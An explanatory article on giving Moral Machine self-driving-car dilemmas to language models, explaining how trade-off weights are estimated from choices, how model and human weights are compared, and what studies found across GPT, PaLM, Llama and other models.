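# Language models as simulated respondents in moral trade-off surveys

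## What is a moral trade-off survey, and why put it to a language model?

A moral trade-off survey asks people to choose between options that set one moral consideration against another, such as saving more lives against respecting the law. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each consideration counts. Since 2023 they have also given these surveys to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with human ones. Much of this work uses questions from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars.

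In a typical Moral Machine question, the brakes of a self-driving car fail just before a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The respondent has to pick one of the two outcomes.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put questions like this one to the public on a website that they launched in June 2016 and hoped would go viral. Visitors who finished a session of 13 dilemmas saw a summary of their choices next to the average of everyone else's, and could share it with their social network. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages. Just under half a million of the participants also filled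 in an optional questionnaire on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion.

The dilemmas varied nine features:

| Feature | What the choice sets against what | How the site varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans or pets | a dog or cat opposite each human |
| Number | more lives or fewer | the same group on both sides, with one to four extra characters on one of them |
| Age | young or old | children, adults and elderly people, matched by gender |
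| Social status | higher or lower | for example executives opposite homeless people |
| Fitness | fit or unfit | athletes, ordinary adults and large people, matched by gender |
| Gender | women or men | the female and male versions of the same character |
| Law | legal crossing or jaywalking | a green signal, a red signal or no signal |
| Relation to the car | passengers or pedestrians | one group in the car, or both groups on the crossing |
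| Intervention | staying on course or swerving | which group dies if the car does nothing |

Software assembled each dilemma from a cast of 20 characters, with one to five on each side. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, each session had 13 dilemmas: two focused on each of the first six features in the table, and one was entirely random. The last three features varied within every dilemma. The first six features yield about 1.42 million distinct pairings of groups. Each pairing can take two settings for intervention, three for the relation to the car and three for the law. These 18 combinations bring the total to roughly 26 million possible dilemmas.

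The dilemmas vary because a single choice does not show which feature drove it. Someone who keeps the car on course in the opening example may want to spare the younger group, protect the people who broke no law, or put passengers ahead of pedestrians, or she may just dislike the idea of a car that swerves into a wall. In other dilemmas the old people sit in the car, or the signal is green, so these four motives no longer all lead to the same choice. With millions of decisions, each feature's effect can be estimated separately. Awad and colleagues expressed each effect as one number, the amount by which switching that feature changes a group's chance of being spared. This number is a trade-off weight, a measure of how strongly one moral consideration moves a respondent's choices when it conflicts with others. The largest weights in the human data were for sparing humans over pets, more lives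 over fewer, and the young over the old.

### What the weights are for

Awad and colleagues started from the practical problem that a machine acting in the world will sometimes have to distribute harm it cannot prevent. A self-driving car does this most dramatically in an unavoidable crash, but it also distributes risk in ordinary traffic, for instance through how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. Somebody has to decide in advance how the car should distribute that harm and risk.

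Suppose a designer wants the car to care about two things, deaths and broken traffic rules. A simple way to write this down is to give every available action a cost:

cost = (weight of a death × expected deaths) + (weight of a violation × rules broken)

The car then takes the action with the lowest weighted total of deaths and rule violations. If one violation weighs as much as two deaths, the car will break a rule to save three people but not to save one. The ratio of the two weights, here two lives per broken rule, is an exchange rate. Leaving the rules out of the formula gives them a weight of zero. A strict ranking ("never break a rule, whatever happens") is the opposite extreme, where no number of lives outweighs a violation. So a system that balances rules against outcomes contains these weights whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

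Engineers or a committee could decide how a self-driving car should weigh lives against each other. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued guidance in 2017. According to Awad and colleagues (2018), it put human life above animal life, prohibited distinctions by personal features such as age, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The guidance is useful, but it doesn't specify how to weigh lives in the cases it leaves open. A survey does provide such weights. It also helps address a concern throughout the 2018 paper that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices they find repugnant, even if the philosophy behind them is good. Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know the public's preferences, but not necessarily to follow them. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) disputes what those preferences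 are, attributing the apparent wish to treat lives unequally to the survey's forced-choice format.

### Why ask a model

An ordinary questionnaire can test one preference, or a simple combination of two or three. Testing nine at once, in enough countries to see how cultures differ, takes far more answers than a normal research budget can pay for. Awad and colleagues judged that testing their design on nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible. The viral website collected enough answers, but from a self-selected sample, which they describe as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population with an interest in driverless cars.

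A language model looks like a way around all this. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) rewrote the dilemmas as text and put 50,000 of them to each of three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Answering that many would take about 3,800 human visitors, each completing a full session. Models are cheap but not free, and GPT-4 got only 10,000 dilemmas because of what OpenAI charged for access. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the exercise to 52 models but cut the number of dilemmas for OpenAI's o1 to 5,000 for the same reason.

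Researchers in other fields had the same idea at about the same time. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, collected sixteen proposals to use models in place of human participants, thirteen of them papers or technical reports and three of them commercial products. Fourteen cited speed and scale. Eight cited cost, including one that put the price of a model at about a thirtieth of the price of workers on a standard online recruitment platform. Eight cited the hope of more diverse data, and six cited protecting people from harm, for instance by running experiments that would be unethical with human subjects. Agnew and colleagues criticize substitution, but they grant that these motives respond to real pressures. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add uses that would be impractical or impossible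 with human participants. Models do not tire, so questionnaires can be much longer. Researchers have also proposed them as proxies for elites and small minorities who rarely answer surveys, and for people in the past.

Language models are appealing respondents for moral trade-off surveys because estimating exchange rates among many considerations takes a lot of questions. People may enjoy answering thirteen questions about who should die, but they would find several hundred unpleasant.

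A simulated respondent is a language model whose answers a researcher uses as if a person had given them. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists several other names for it, including "silicon samples" and "simulated participants", and argues that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. Part of the difficulty is that even fifty thousand answers from GPT-3.5 all come from one source. They measure GPT-3.5's tendencies very precisely, but whether they carry any information about people depends on what the model was doing when it answered, and that depends heavily on the question.

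### Three readings of a model's answer

Go back to the car with the failed brakes, and call staying on course Case 1 and swerving Case 2. A researcher could attach any of these questions to the description:

- "Which case is better for autonomous driving, Case 1 or Case 2?"
- "Out of 100 visitors to the Moral Machine website, how many would choose Case 1?"
- "A 67-year-old retired teacher in Osaka sees this dilemma. Which case does she choose?"

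The wording about autonomous driving is close to Takemoto's, while the visitors and the teacher are illustrations. The answers to all three questions can be stored in the same spreadsheet column, but the questions ask for different things. The difference is clearest when we consider what would make each answer wrong.

Asking a model which case is better tests its own disposition, meaning what this particular system picks when asked for its judgement. No human survey could show that answer to be mistaken. If the model picks swerving and most people would not, its answer differs from the majority's, as many individual people's answers do. The question about 100 visitors calls for a prediction of what people in general would say. It has a correct answer, at least in principle, which one could find by showing the dilemma to visitors and counting their responses. A model could get it right while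 favouring the opposite outcome itself, much as a pollster can forecast a victory for a party she would never vote for. The question about the teacher calls for an imitation of a specified person, and the correct answer is whatever she, or people like her, would choose.

Only prediction and imitation are strictly simulation, because in both the model is meant to match human answers that exist independently of it. A model's disposition may resemble human answers, even closely, but the model was not prompted to match them.

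Researchers drew parts of this distinction early on. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) measured a model's default opinions by asking survey questions with no added context, and separately measured its answers after a description of the group it should emulate. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) contrasted two prompts about a confusing sentence. One asks the model to classify the sentence. The other says that an experimenter has asked a Ms. Olson whether the sentence is grammatical, and the model completes her reply. Researchers can simulate another participant by changing the name.

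In practice, prediction and imitation overlap. A prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is a survey respondent with certain attributes, then a few lines later asks it to "predict the most likely answer for this respondent". Hullman and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, the "digital twin", in which the prompt contains a person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript and the model must predict that person's responses.

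Evidence from opinion surveys suggests that a model can predict people's answers fairly well and still do badly when it plays the respondents. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave models 59 questions on economic opinion from a Pew Research Center panel in two forms. In one, the model answered many times as an individual participant, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it directly stated what share of people would choose each option. They scored both by their distance from the real distribution of answers, so lower scores are better. Spreading the answers evenly over the options, which requires no knowledge of public opinion, scores 0.582. The assistant version of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.347 when it predicted the distribution and 0.643 when it played the participants.

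The base version of Olmo, which had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no such gap (0.460 when predicting, 0.443 when playing participants). Grief-Albert and colleagues think much of the conflict among earlier findings on simulated opinion comes from mixing up the two tasks. Their questions were about economics rather than life and death, and they could not test base versions of the largest commercial models, which the companies do not release. I would still be surprised if the choice of task made no difference for moral dilemmas.

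Most studies that gave the Moral Machine to language models asked for the model's own judgement and compared it with the human data. Takemoto told each model to "indicate which case is better for autonomous driving", and bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompt for all 52 of their models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asked its models what they thought was "the moral course of action" and compared the replies with aggregate human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether larger models come closer to human preferences.

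Asking in this way gives the model the survey much as people got it, since the website asked its human visitors "What should the self-driving car do?" It also measures the model's own disposition, which is what needs measuring if carmakers are going to build language models into vehicles, the prospect that motivated Takemoto. But it makes the comparison with people slightly odd, because the human weights average over millions of respondents who disagree with each other, while the model's weights come from one system answering repeatedly. A single person who always saved the larger group would also land far from the human average, and nobody would conclude that she was a poor imitation of a human being. For a designer who wants the public's weights, the distance between model and public shows how far the two disagree, but not how well the model would have done if someone had asked it what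 the public thinks.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) includes Moral Machine dilemmas among its 20 datasets. It pairs each question with a description of the people who answered it, and scores a model on how closely its predicted distribution of answers matches the real one.

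## How are trade-off weights calculated from choices and compared with human ones?

The Moral Machine studies get their weights from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Conjoint analysts call the change in a group's chance of being spared when one feature switches an average marginal component effect (AMCE), because they average it over everything else that varies. For age:

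AMCE = Σ [P(spared | young, r) − P(spared | elderly, r)] × P(r)

Each r is one combination of the other features, such as "in the car, and dies if the car stays on course". P(r) is how often that combination comes up, and the sum runs over all combinations. In the human data the AMCE for age is 0.49, so visitors to the website spared young groups 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones.

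We can read this difference as an effect of age on the choice because software drew the features at random. Young groups were therefore no more likely than elderly ones to have a green signal or to sit in the car. In real crashes, children might survive more often because drivers slow down near schools, regardless of whom people would rather save.

The causal reading also assumes that answers don't depend on a dilemma's place in the session or on which side of the screen an outcome appears. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions by estimating the nine effects separately for each of the 13 places in a session and for each side of the screen. The estimates differed a little but never changed direction. A language model needs the same check, since it may favour an option because it comes first. If a text version of the survey always listed staying on course first, this bias would look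 exactly like a preference for inaction.

*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which contains the files for Takemoto's study, stores each dilemma as two rows, one per group, with a column that holds 1 if the respondent saved that group and 0 if not. A linear regression of this column on one feature gives the difference between two averages, which is the AMCE. *MoCa* (2023), which compares models and people on short stories about causation and morality, computes the same difference directly and notes that it is zero when a respondent has no preference.

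Two of the nine features need restricted comparisons. Passengers never face a traffic signal, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would mix the effect of being in the car with the effect of the law. Awad and colleagues therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only where there was no signal, and lawful with unlawful crossing only where both groups were pedestrians.

### When the groups differ on one feature

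In the Moral Machine the two groups always differ on the feature under test: a young group faces an older one, and never another young one. This makes the AMCE easy to translate. If a respondent spares the young group in a share p of the dilemmas, she spares the older group in the remaining 1 − p, and the difference is

AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An AMCE of 0.6 means that a respondent spares the favoured group 80% of the time, and 0.9 means 95%. The human AMCE is 0.49 for age, which corresponds to about 75%, and 0.06 for inaction, which means people kept the car on course in 53% of dilemmas.

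The same moral preferences can produce different weights under different survey designs. Suppose that half of the age dilemmas set two groups of the same age against each other. Age can't decide those, so young and old groups in them each survive half the time on average. Including these cases moves both survival rates halfway towards 50% and cuts the AMCE from 2p − 1 to half of that. Awad and colleagues added a few same-type pairings late in the project but kept them out of the main results. They expected that giving such pairings equal representation would halve five of the nine effects and raise the effects of law, intervention and relation to the car.

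### Why an AMCE is not yet a weight

A designer can't use AMCEs directly as the weights in a cost formula, partly because AMCEs can't exceed 1. Someone who always saves a human over a dog and always saves five people over one has an AMCE of 1 for both attributes, even if one attribute matters far more to her.

The standard remedy is the logit choice model. It gives each group a score V, which adds up the group's features, each multiplied by a coefficient. The respondent tends to spare the group with the higher score, and does so more reliably as the gap grows:

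P(A spared) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The gap in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). When the groups differ on one feature only, this is that feature's coefficient. If a respondent spares the favoured group 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.94. The second preference is more than twice as strong as the first on this scale, but only 50% stronger when measured by the AMCEs of 0.6 and 0.9. The AMCE compresses differences even more near 100%. Going from 95% to 99% adds only 0.08 to the AMCE but raises the log-odds from 2.94 to 4.60. At 100% there is no finite coefficient, and the choices show only that the weight is large.

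The ratio of two such coefficients gives an exchange rate. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which fitted models to Moral Machine choices, lists weights for individual characters: 1.291 for a girl, 0.692 for a man and 0.263 for an old man. If these weights add up across a group, one girl balances about 1.9 men, or 4.9 old men. A committee could debate these ratios, which it could not have obtained from the AMCE for age.

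An AMCE also depends on which other considerations a dilemma involves. An invented respondent might have a coefficient of 3 for youth and 0.5 for keeping the car on course. In age dilemmas she nearly always saves the young, keeping the car on course 97% of the time when that saves them and 8% of the time when it saves the old. This averages 52%, which gives inaction an AMCE of about 0.05. When both groups are the same age, she stays on course 62% of the time and the AMCE is 0.24, although her coefficient for inaction is still 0.5. So the human value of 0.06 doesn't establish that people hardly mind whether the car swerves, because the dilemmas in the main data always involved another consideration too.

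Logit assumes that considerations add up in a particular way, but five deaths may not weigh five times as much as one. The AMCE needs no such assumption, as Awad and colleagues point out, so it can safely describe the choices even where it is a poor guide to the weights behind them. Logit coefficients also mix strength of preference with consistency. A respondent who answers carefully has larger coefficients throughout than one who holds the same views but sometimes clicks at random. Taking a ratio of coefficients largely cancels this out, which is a good reason to compare exchange rates rather than raw coefficients.

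### The distance from human weights

Most comparisons of models with people on the Moral Machine have stayed with AMCEs. Takemoto reduced each comparison to one number, the Euclidean distance between the model's nine AMCEs and the human ones:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's value for a feature and h is the human one. A distance of 0 means that the two agree on all nine features. Dividing the distance by 3, the square root of the number of features, gives the typical gap per feature. A distance of 0.6 therefore means a typical gap of 0.2, or 10 percentage points in how often the respondent spares the favoured side. The same distance could also come from a gap of 0.6 on one feature and perfect matches on the other eight.

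The scale also needs a reference point for a respondent who ignores the dilemma and flips a coin. Her AMCEs are all zero, so her distance depends only on the human values. The table lists these values as rounded by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, with the more exact figures for age and inaction from Awad and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from these values. The log-odds are only a rough guide to the coefficients, since other features varied too.

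| Side that people favour | Human AMCE | How often people spare it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% | 1.39 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | 80–85% | 1.39–1.73 |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% | 1.07 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 65–70% | 0.62–0.85 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.3 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 |
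| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 0.12 |

The square root of the sum of the nine squared human AMCEs is between 1.10 and 1.19. A respondent who chooses at random has expected AMCEs of zero, so their distance from the human weights is about 1.1 to 1.2. A model at a distance of 0.6 is about half as far from the human average.

Suppose a respondent always takes the majority's side on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender. Her AMCE is 1 on each of those six features and close to zero on the other three, which never determine her choices. Her distance from the human average is about 1.6, which is larger than the coin's, even though she never goes against the majority on the six. Being too decisive adds a lot to the distance, especially on gender and fitness, where the human average is near zero.

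Language models often answer more uniformly than a crowd does, which can make their AMCEs larger even when their exchange rates are the same. If one respondent has coefficients of 1 for age and 1.5 for number, and another has 2 and 3, both weigh number one and a half times as heavily as age. But the first has AMCEs of 0.46 for age and 0.64 for number, while the second has 0.76 and 0.91, a Euclidean distance of 0.4. Takemoto suggested that the pronounced preferences of his models might reflect a tendency towards "more uncompromising decisions". The difference from human preferences could come partly from consistency and partly from format, since the models read a detailed text while most website visitors looked at icons. Visitors who opened the website's written description also had larger AMCEs, and Awad and colleagues concluded that their published effects may be too small.

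The distance also ignores the direction of a disagreement. Start from a model that matches people exactly and change one thing at a time:

- It always saves humans over pets, where people do so 80% of the time. Distance: 0.4.
- It favours men over women as mildly as people favour women over men. Distance: 0.2.
- It favours the homeless over executives as strongly as people favour executives. Distance: 0.6.

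Hardly anyone would mind the first change, yet it counts for twice as much as reversing a preference between the sexes. Whether the third is a fault depends on what one thinks of the human preference. Species, number and age also count for more than the other six features, making up about four fifths of the coin-flipper's squared distance. A model that matched people on those three and flipped coins on the other six would therefore score between 0.49 and 0.56, which looks moderately human, even though the law would have no effect on its choices. *MoCa* criticizes aggregate agreement for comparing "highly complicated systems with a single number", and plots the effect of each factor separately instead. The Moral Machine studies also publish the nine AMCEs, which are more useful to read than the overall score.

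Disagreement among people is lost even earlier, when the human AMCEs are calculated. An AMCE of 0.6 for saving more lives could mean that everyone saves the larger group four times out of five, or that 80% of people always save the larger group and 20% always save the smaller. In the second case, nobody has an individual preference of 0.6, so a model that matched the average perfectly would not match any individual. Awad and colleagues report that all nine preferences had the same direction in every demographic group they compared, but this finding also describes group averages.

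The human values also depend on the analyst's choices. In Takemoto's chart, the human mark for saving more lives shows the effect of four extra people, while the models' main marker shows the mean effect of one to four. The effect grows with the number of extra people, so readers who compare the two will underestimate the models' preference for saving more lives relative to the human one.

For national comparisons, the project's public website uses another scale, which runs from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. Ng and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68, but Japanese respondents still favour the larger group. Subtracting a model's AMCE from such a score would be meaningless. Ng and Kasneci avoid the problem by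 testing whether a model puts countries in the right order, which requires no common unit.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which applied the distance measure to 75 model configurations, acknowledges that no one has yet validated the link between a smaller distance and better real-world judgement.

### What the standard errors cover

With 50,000 dilemmas, the AMCEs look extremely precise. If the six character features get equal shares, about 8,300 dilemmas test age. A model that spares the young in 80% of them has an AMCE of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.009. That standard error measures how much the result would vary if Takemoto drew new dilemmas from the same generator and put them to the same model in the same words, but not how much it would change if the wording were different.

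*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) asked each participant to make 13 choices about which of two AI systems it would be more wrong to harm. One person's answers are not independent, so the study clustered its standard errors by participant, which in effect treats each person rather than each answer as the unit of evidence. Awad and colleagues did the same. This method doesn't work for a study of GPT-3.5 because the model is a single respondent and therefore a single cluster, and variation between clusters can't be estimated from only one.

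Suppose, for illustration, that rewording the question shifts a model's AMCE with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using one wording would then leave an uncertainty of about 0.1 whether the model answered 50,000 dilemmas or five million. Splitting the original 50,000 across ten wordings would reduce it to roughly 0.03. The actual size of the shifts has to be measured, and a study with only one wording cannot detect them at any sample size.

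Repeating a story many times measures how consistently a model answers it, but gives almost no evidence of how the model would answer a new one. Ng and Kasneci collected 57,600 decisions from four models about whom a robot should help first. They used nine scenarios, three for each preference they tested, in four languages and four prompting styles, and repeated every prompt 100 times. The three scenarios for status paired a chief executive with a homeless patient in rehabilitation, a star pupil with an ordinary one when both wanted a robotics kit, and a celebrity with an ordinary traveller when both needed a new ticket.

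Human benchmarks have this kind of uncertainty too. The standard error of the human age effect is 0.0008, but if Bigman and Gray are right about the forced-choice format, the human AMCEs could be off by far more than that.

### What happens to refusals

Some models decline to choose who should die. Takemoto counted a response as valid only if it clearly picked one of the two cases, and dropped the rest before calculating anything. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave valid answers to about 95% of the dilemmas, PaLM 2 to almost all, and the smaller Llama 2 model to about 80%. A larger Llama 2 model answered almost none, so he left it out.

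Dropping refusals does no harm if the model refuses at random. It biases the result if the model refuses where it would have chosen differently. Let f be the share of dilemmas on some feature that the model refuses, a the AMCE among those it answers, and x the AMCE it would have had on the ones it refused. The AMCE over all dilemmas is then

(1 − f) × a + f × x

With 20% refusals and an AMCE of 0.6 among the answers, the full figure is 0.48 + 0.2x, where x is the AMCE for the refused scenarios. Since x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the full figure can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.68, a range more than ten times as wide as the 95% confidence interval from sampling. At 5% refusals, the range shrinks to 0.52 to 0.62, which is tolerable for most purposes.

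Using the formula assumes that the model would have made some choice. If a refusal instead means that the model won't rank the two groups, it is more natural to count it as a tie (x = 0), which lowers the AMCE in the example to 0.48. The right treatment depends on how the result will be used. A car has to do something when its brakes fail, so its designer needs to know what the system does when it can't abstain. In a description of the model's disposition, the refusal is itself a finding. Human visitors had no button for refusing and could only leave the site.

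Refusals may also cluster on particular features, in which case the overall valid response rate is misleading. If a model answered only one in twenty dilemmas about social status but every other dilemma, its overall rate would still be 84%. Its AMCE for status would be based only on the few status dilemmas it answered, yet it would count as much in the distance as each of the other eight AMCEs.

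## How close do models come to human weights in driving dilemmas?

Takemoto ran the first large comparison in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and a small chat version of Llama 2 from Meta. Newer products have replaced all four, but later models differ from people in many of the same ways.

| Model | Valid answers | Strongest preferences | Reversals of the human preference |
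|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47,457 of 50,000 | more lives, humans over pets, women over men | fitness |
| GPT-4 | 9,502 of 10,000 | humans over pets, more lives, lawful over unlawful | fitness |
| PaLM 2 | 49,989 of 50,000 | pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men | fitness, number, social status |
| Llama 2 | 39,836 of 50,000 | more lives, higher status, passengers over pedestrians | relation to the car, gender, law |

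Three of the four models clearly favoured saving humans over pets, and Llama 2 was close to neutral. Three favoured saving more lives, while PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer. Overall, the two OpenAI models came closest to the human weights and PaLM 2 was furthest from them.

Because a preference for more deaths is odd, Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices. He used dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians, there was no signal and the car did not swerve, which removed the other likely motives. When PaLM 2 saved the smaller group, it often explained that this would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same reason for saving unfit people over athletes, although the two groups were the same size. Takemoto didn't count how often this happened, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. Still, a respondent who didn't care about numbers would have no reason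 to cite them. I think PaLM 2 more likely confused who died in which case, since each case describes both the dead and the spared. If so, its AMCE for number reflects poor reading as well as any moral preference, and we can't separate the two using the AMCE alone.

### Fifty-two models and a coin

bin Ahmad and Takemoto repeated the exercise with 52 models, including several versions each of GPT, Claude and Gemini and a range of open models, whose files anyone can download. The median distance from human weights was 0.9 for the proprietary models and 1.2 for the open ones. GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6.

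Answering at random gives a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2 from the public, so roughly half of the open models were no closer than chance. The median proprietary model was closer, but the rate at which it spared the favoured side still typically differed from the public's by 15 percentage points per feature.

Being too decisive also adds to the distance, so this doesn't mean that half of the open models answered at random. Suppose a respondent weighs all nine features in the same proportions as the public but answers more consistently, so that every log-odds value is twice the human one. An AMCE of a then becomes 2a/(1 + a²), which turns 0.49 for age into 0.79 and 0.6 for species into 0.88. The respondent's distance from the human weights comes to about 0.66. This calculation is rough because the other features in a dilemma also affect each AMCE. But it suggests that a distance like GPT-4's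 could come from a respondent who applies the public's relative weights more consistently, or from one with quite different relative weights.

### What size buys

Among the open models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance, so larger models tended to be closer to people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* followed this up by testing 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each configuration answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Some wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, which the study calls extended reasoning.

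Distance from human weights fell roughly as model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. The table below applies the study's published coefficients to four model sizes. The predicted distances come from the study's statistical model with size as the only predictor, and the effects of reasoning come from its full statistical model.

| Parameters | Predicted distance | Effect of extended reasoning on distance |
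|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% lower |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 20% lower |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 9% lower |
| 1 trillion | 0.71 | 4% higher |

On this fit, a typical model gets closer to human weights than a coin flip does somewhere between 5 and 11 billion parameters. Smaller models are further from human weights than the coin flip. Random mistakes can't explain this, because a model that answered purely at random would be as far away as the coin flip, so the smaller models must have strong tendencies that people don't share.

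The distance also shrinks very slowly with size alone. With an exponent of 0.10, a model has to be about a thousand times as large to halve it. I wouldn't extrapolate the curve far, because it explains only half of the variation in the logged distances (R² = 0.50), and a plain logarithmic curve fits almost as well (R² = 0.47). The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also uncertain, since the companies don't disclose them and the study took estimates from a paper about detecting errors in clinical notes.

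Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size. Adding the release date didn't improve the fit (p = 0.76). However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

As of early October 2026, no full Moral Machine run on models released that year appears to have been published. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the classic trolley problem, and all five would divert the trolley to kill one worker instead of five. This agrees with the usual preference for saving more people, but a single dilemma can't show how strong that preference is.

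In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models predicted people's choices in Moral Machine dilemmas and could then pass the decision to someone else. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models predicted correctly about 70% of the time. A forecaster who always named the side that people favour on the feature under test would do about as well if the six character features came up equally often. The models passed between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas to someone else, which suggests that models in the other studies made clear choices partly because they weren't offered that option.

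### Exaggeration, reversal and indifference

Two models can be equally far from the human weights in different ways, so it helps to separate weights that are too large, weights with the wrong sign and weights that are missing.

GPT-4 is the clearest case of exaggeration. Its AMCEs for species and number are above 0.9, while the human values are about 0.6 for species and 0.6 to 0.7 for number. People save the pet or the smaller group in roughly one dilemma out of five, and GPT-4 does so in fewer than one out of twenty. Greater consistency alone could produce this gap, but the ranking of GPT-4's preferences also differs from the human one. In Takemoto's run, GPT-4's third-strongest preference was for people who obey the law, while the public's third-strongest is for the young. GPT-3.5's top three included a preference for women over men, which is one of the weakest of the nine preferences among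 people.

The most common reversal in Takemoto's data concerns fitness. People favour the fit with an AMCE of 0.2, but three of his four models mildly favoured the unfit. Some models in the larger run also put passengers ahead of pedestrians, as Llama 2 had done. If their preference for passengers is as mild as the human preference for pedestrians, this reversal adds at most 0.2 to the distance from human weights. It matters much more in a cost formula, because a weight with the wrong sign makes the car protect its occupants at the expense of people on the crossing when the public leans the other way.

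Late versions of GPT-3.5 are nearly indifferent to age, with an AMCE close to zero. That gap alone puts a model at a distance of 0.49 from the human weights. A near-zero AMCE is hard to interpret because the model could be treating all ages alike on principle, failing to register the ages, or choosing at random. Random choice is plausible, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that some models choose at random on several features when the data are balanced.

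### Changes between versions of one product

How often GPT-3.5 saved lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers depended on the version. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that one version saved the lawful group in about 85% of dilemmas (an AMCE of 0.7), while another saved it in about half (an AMCE of about 0).

This change would barely affect the distance measure. The human AMCE for law is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the two versions are about equally far from it on opposite sides. A company that monitored only the overall score could therefore replace the model that follows traffic rules most strictly with one that ignores traffic signals and see no difference.

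Gemini 1.5 Flash also switched between favoring pedestrians and favoring passengers from one version to the next. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that updates didn't consistently bring a product's preferences closer to people's. A result for "GPT-3.5" is a result for one dated snapshot, such as the June 2023 version that Takemoto used, so anyone reusing the measured weights has to check that the product still runs on that snapshot.

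### Two studies with other designs

*Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of a smaller set of features than the Moral Machine's, instead of sampling scenarios at random. Each scenario set a group of passengers against a group of pedestrians, who were crossing either legally or illegally. Each group had two, four or six people, with one of three shares of young people, one of three shares of women and one of three levels of fatality risk. The study presented the resulting 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios to four versions of GPT-4 and to Mistral Large.

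GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large saved the pedestrians in every scenario, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always did. Only the original GPT-4's choices varied enough for a logit model to be informative, and it still strongly favoured pedestrians. If four passengers and four pedestrians were the same mix of people and faced the same 40% risk of death, the published coefficients imply that GPT-4 would save the passengers in either 0.2% or 3% of cases, depending on how the pedestrians crossed. The human average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.1 implies that people save passengers about 45% of the time.

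The design makes this contrast difficult to interpret, however. Saving the pedestrians was always Case 1, and it always meant swerving into a barrier. A model that favoured pedestrians, one that favoured swerving and one that always picked the first case would all have given identical answers. The pedestrians also faced a higher risk of death on average (60% against 40%), so a model that minimized deaths would also tend to save them. The models' explanations do mention pedestrian safety, but PaLM 2's false death counts show that such explanations are weak evidence.

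The coefficients for GPT-4 are informative about other features because those varied within each group. Changing the passengers from no young people to all young people counted 1.9 times as much as changing them from all men to all women. Among pedestrians, gender counted slightly more than youth. In the Moral Machine data, the log-odds for age are about five times those for gender. The comparison is loose because "young" here covers ages 5 to 29, but it fits Takemoto's finding that GPT models overweight gender.

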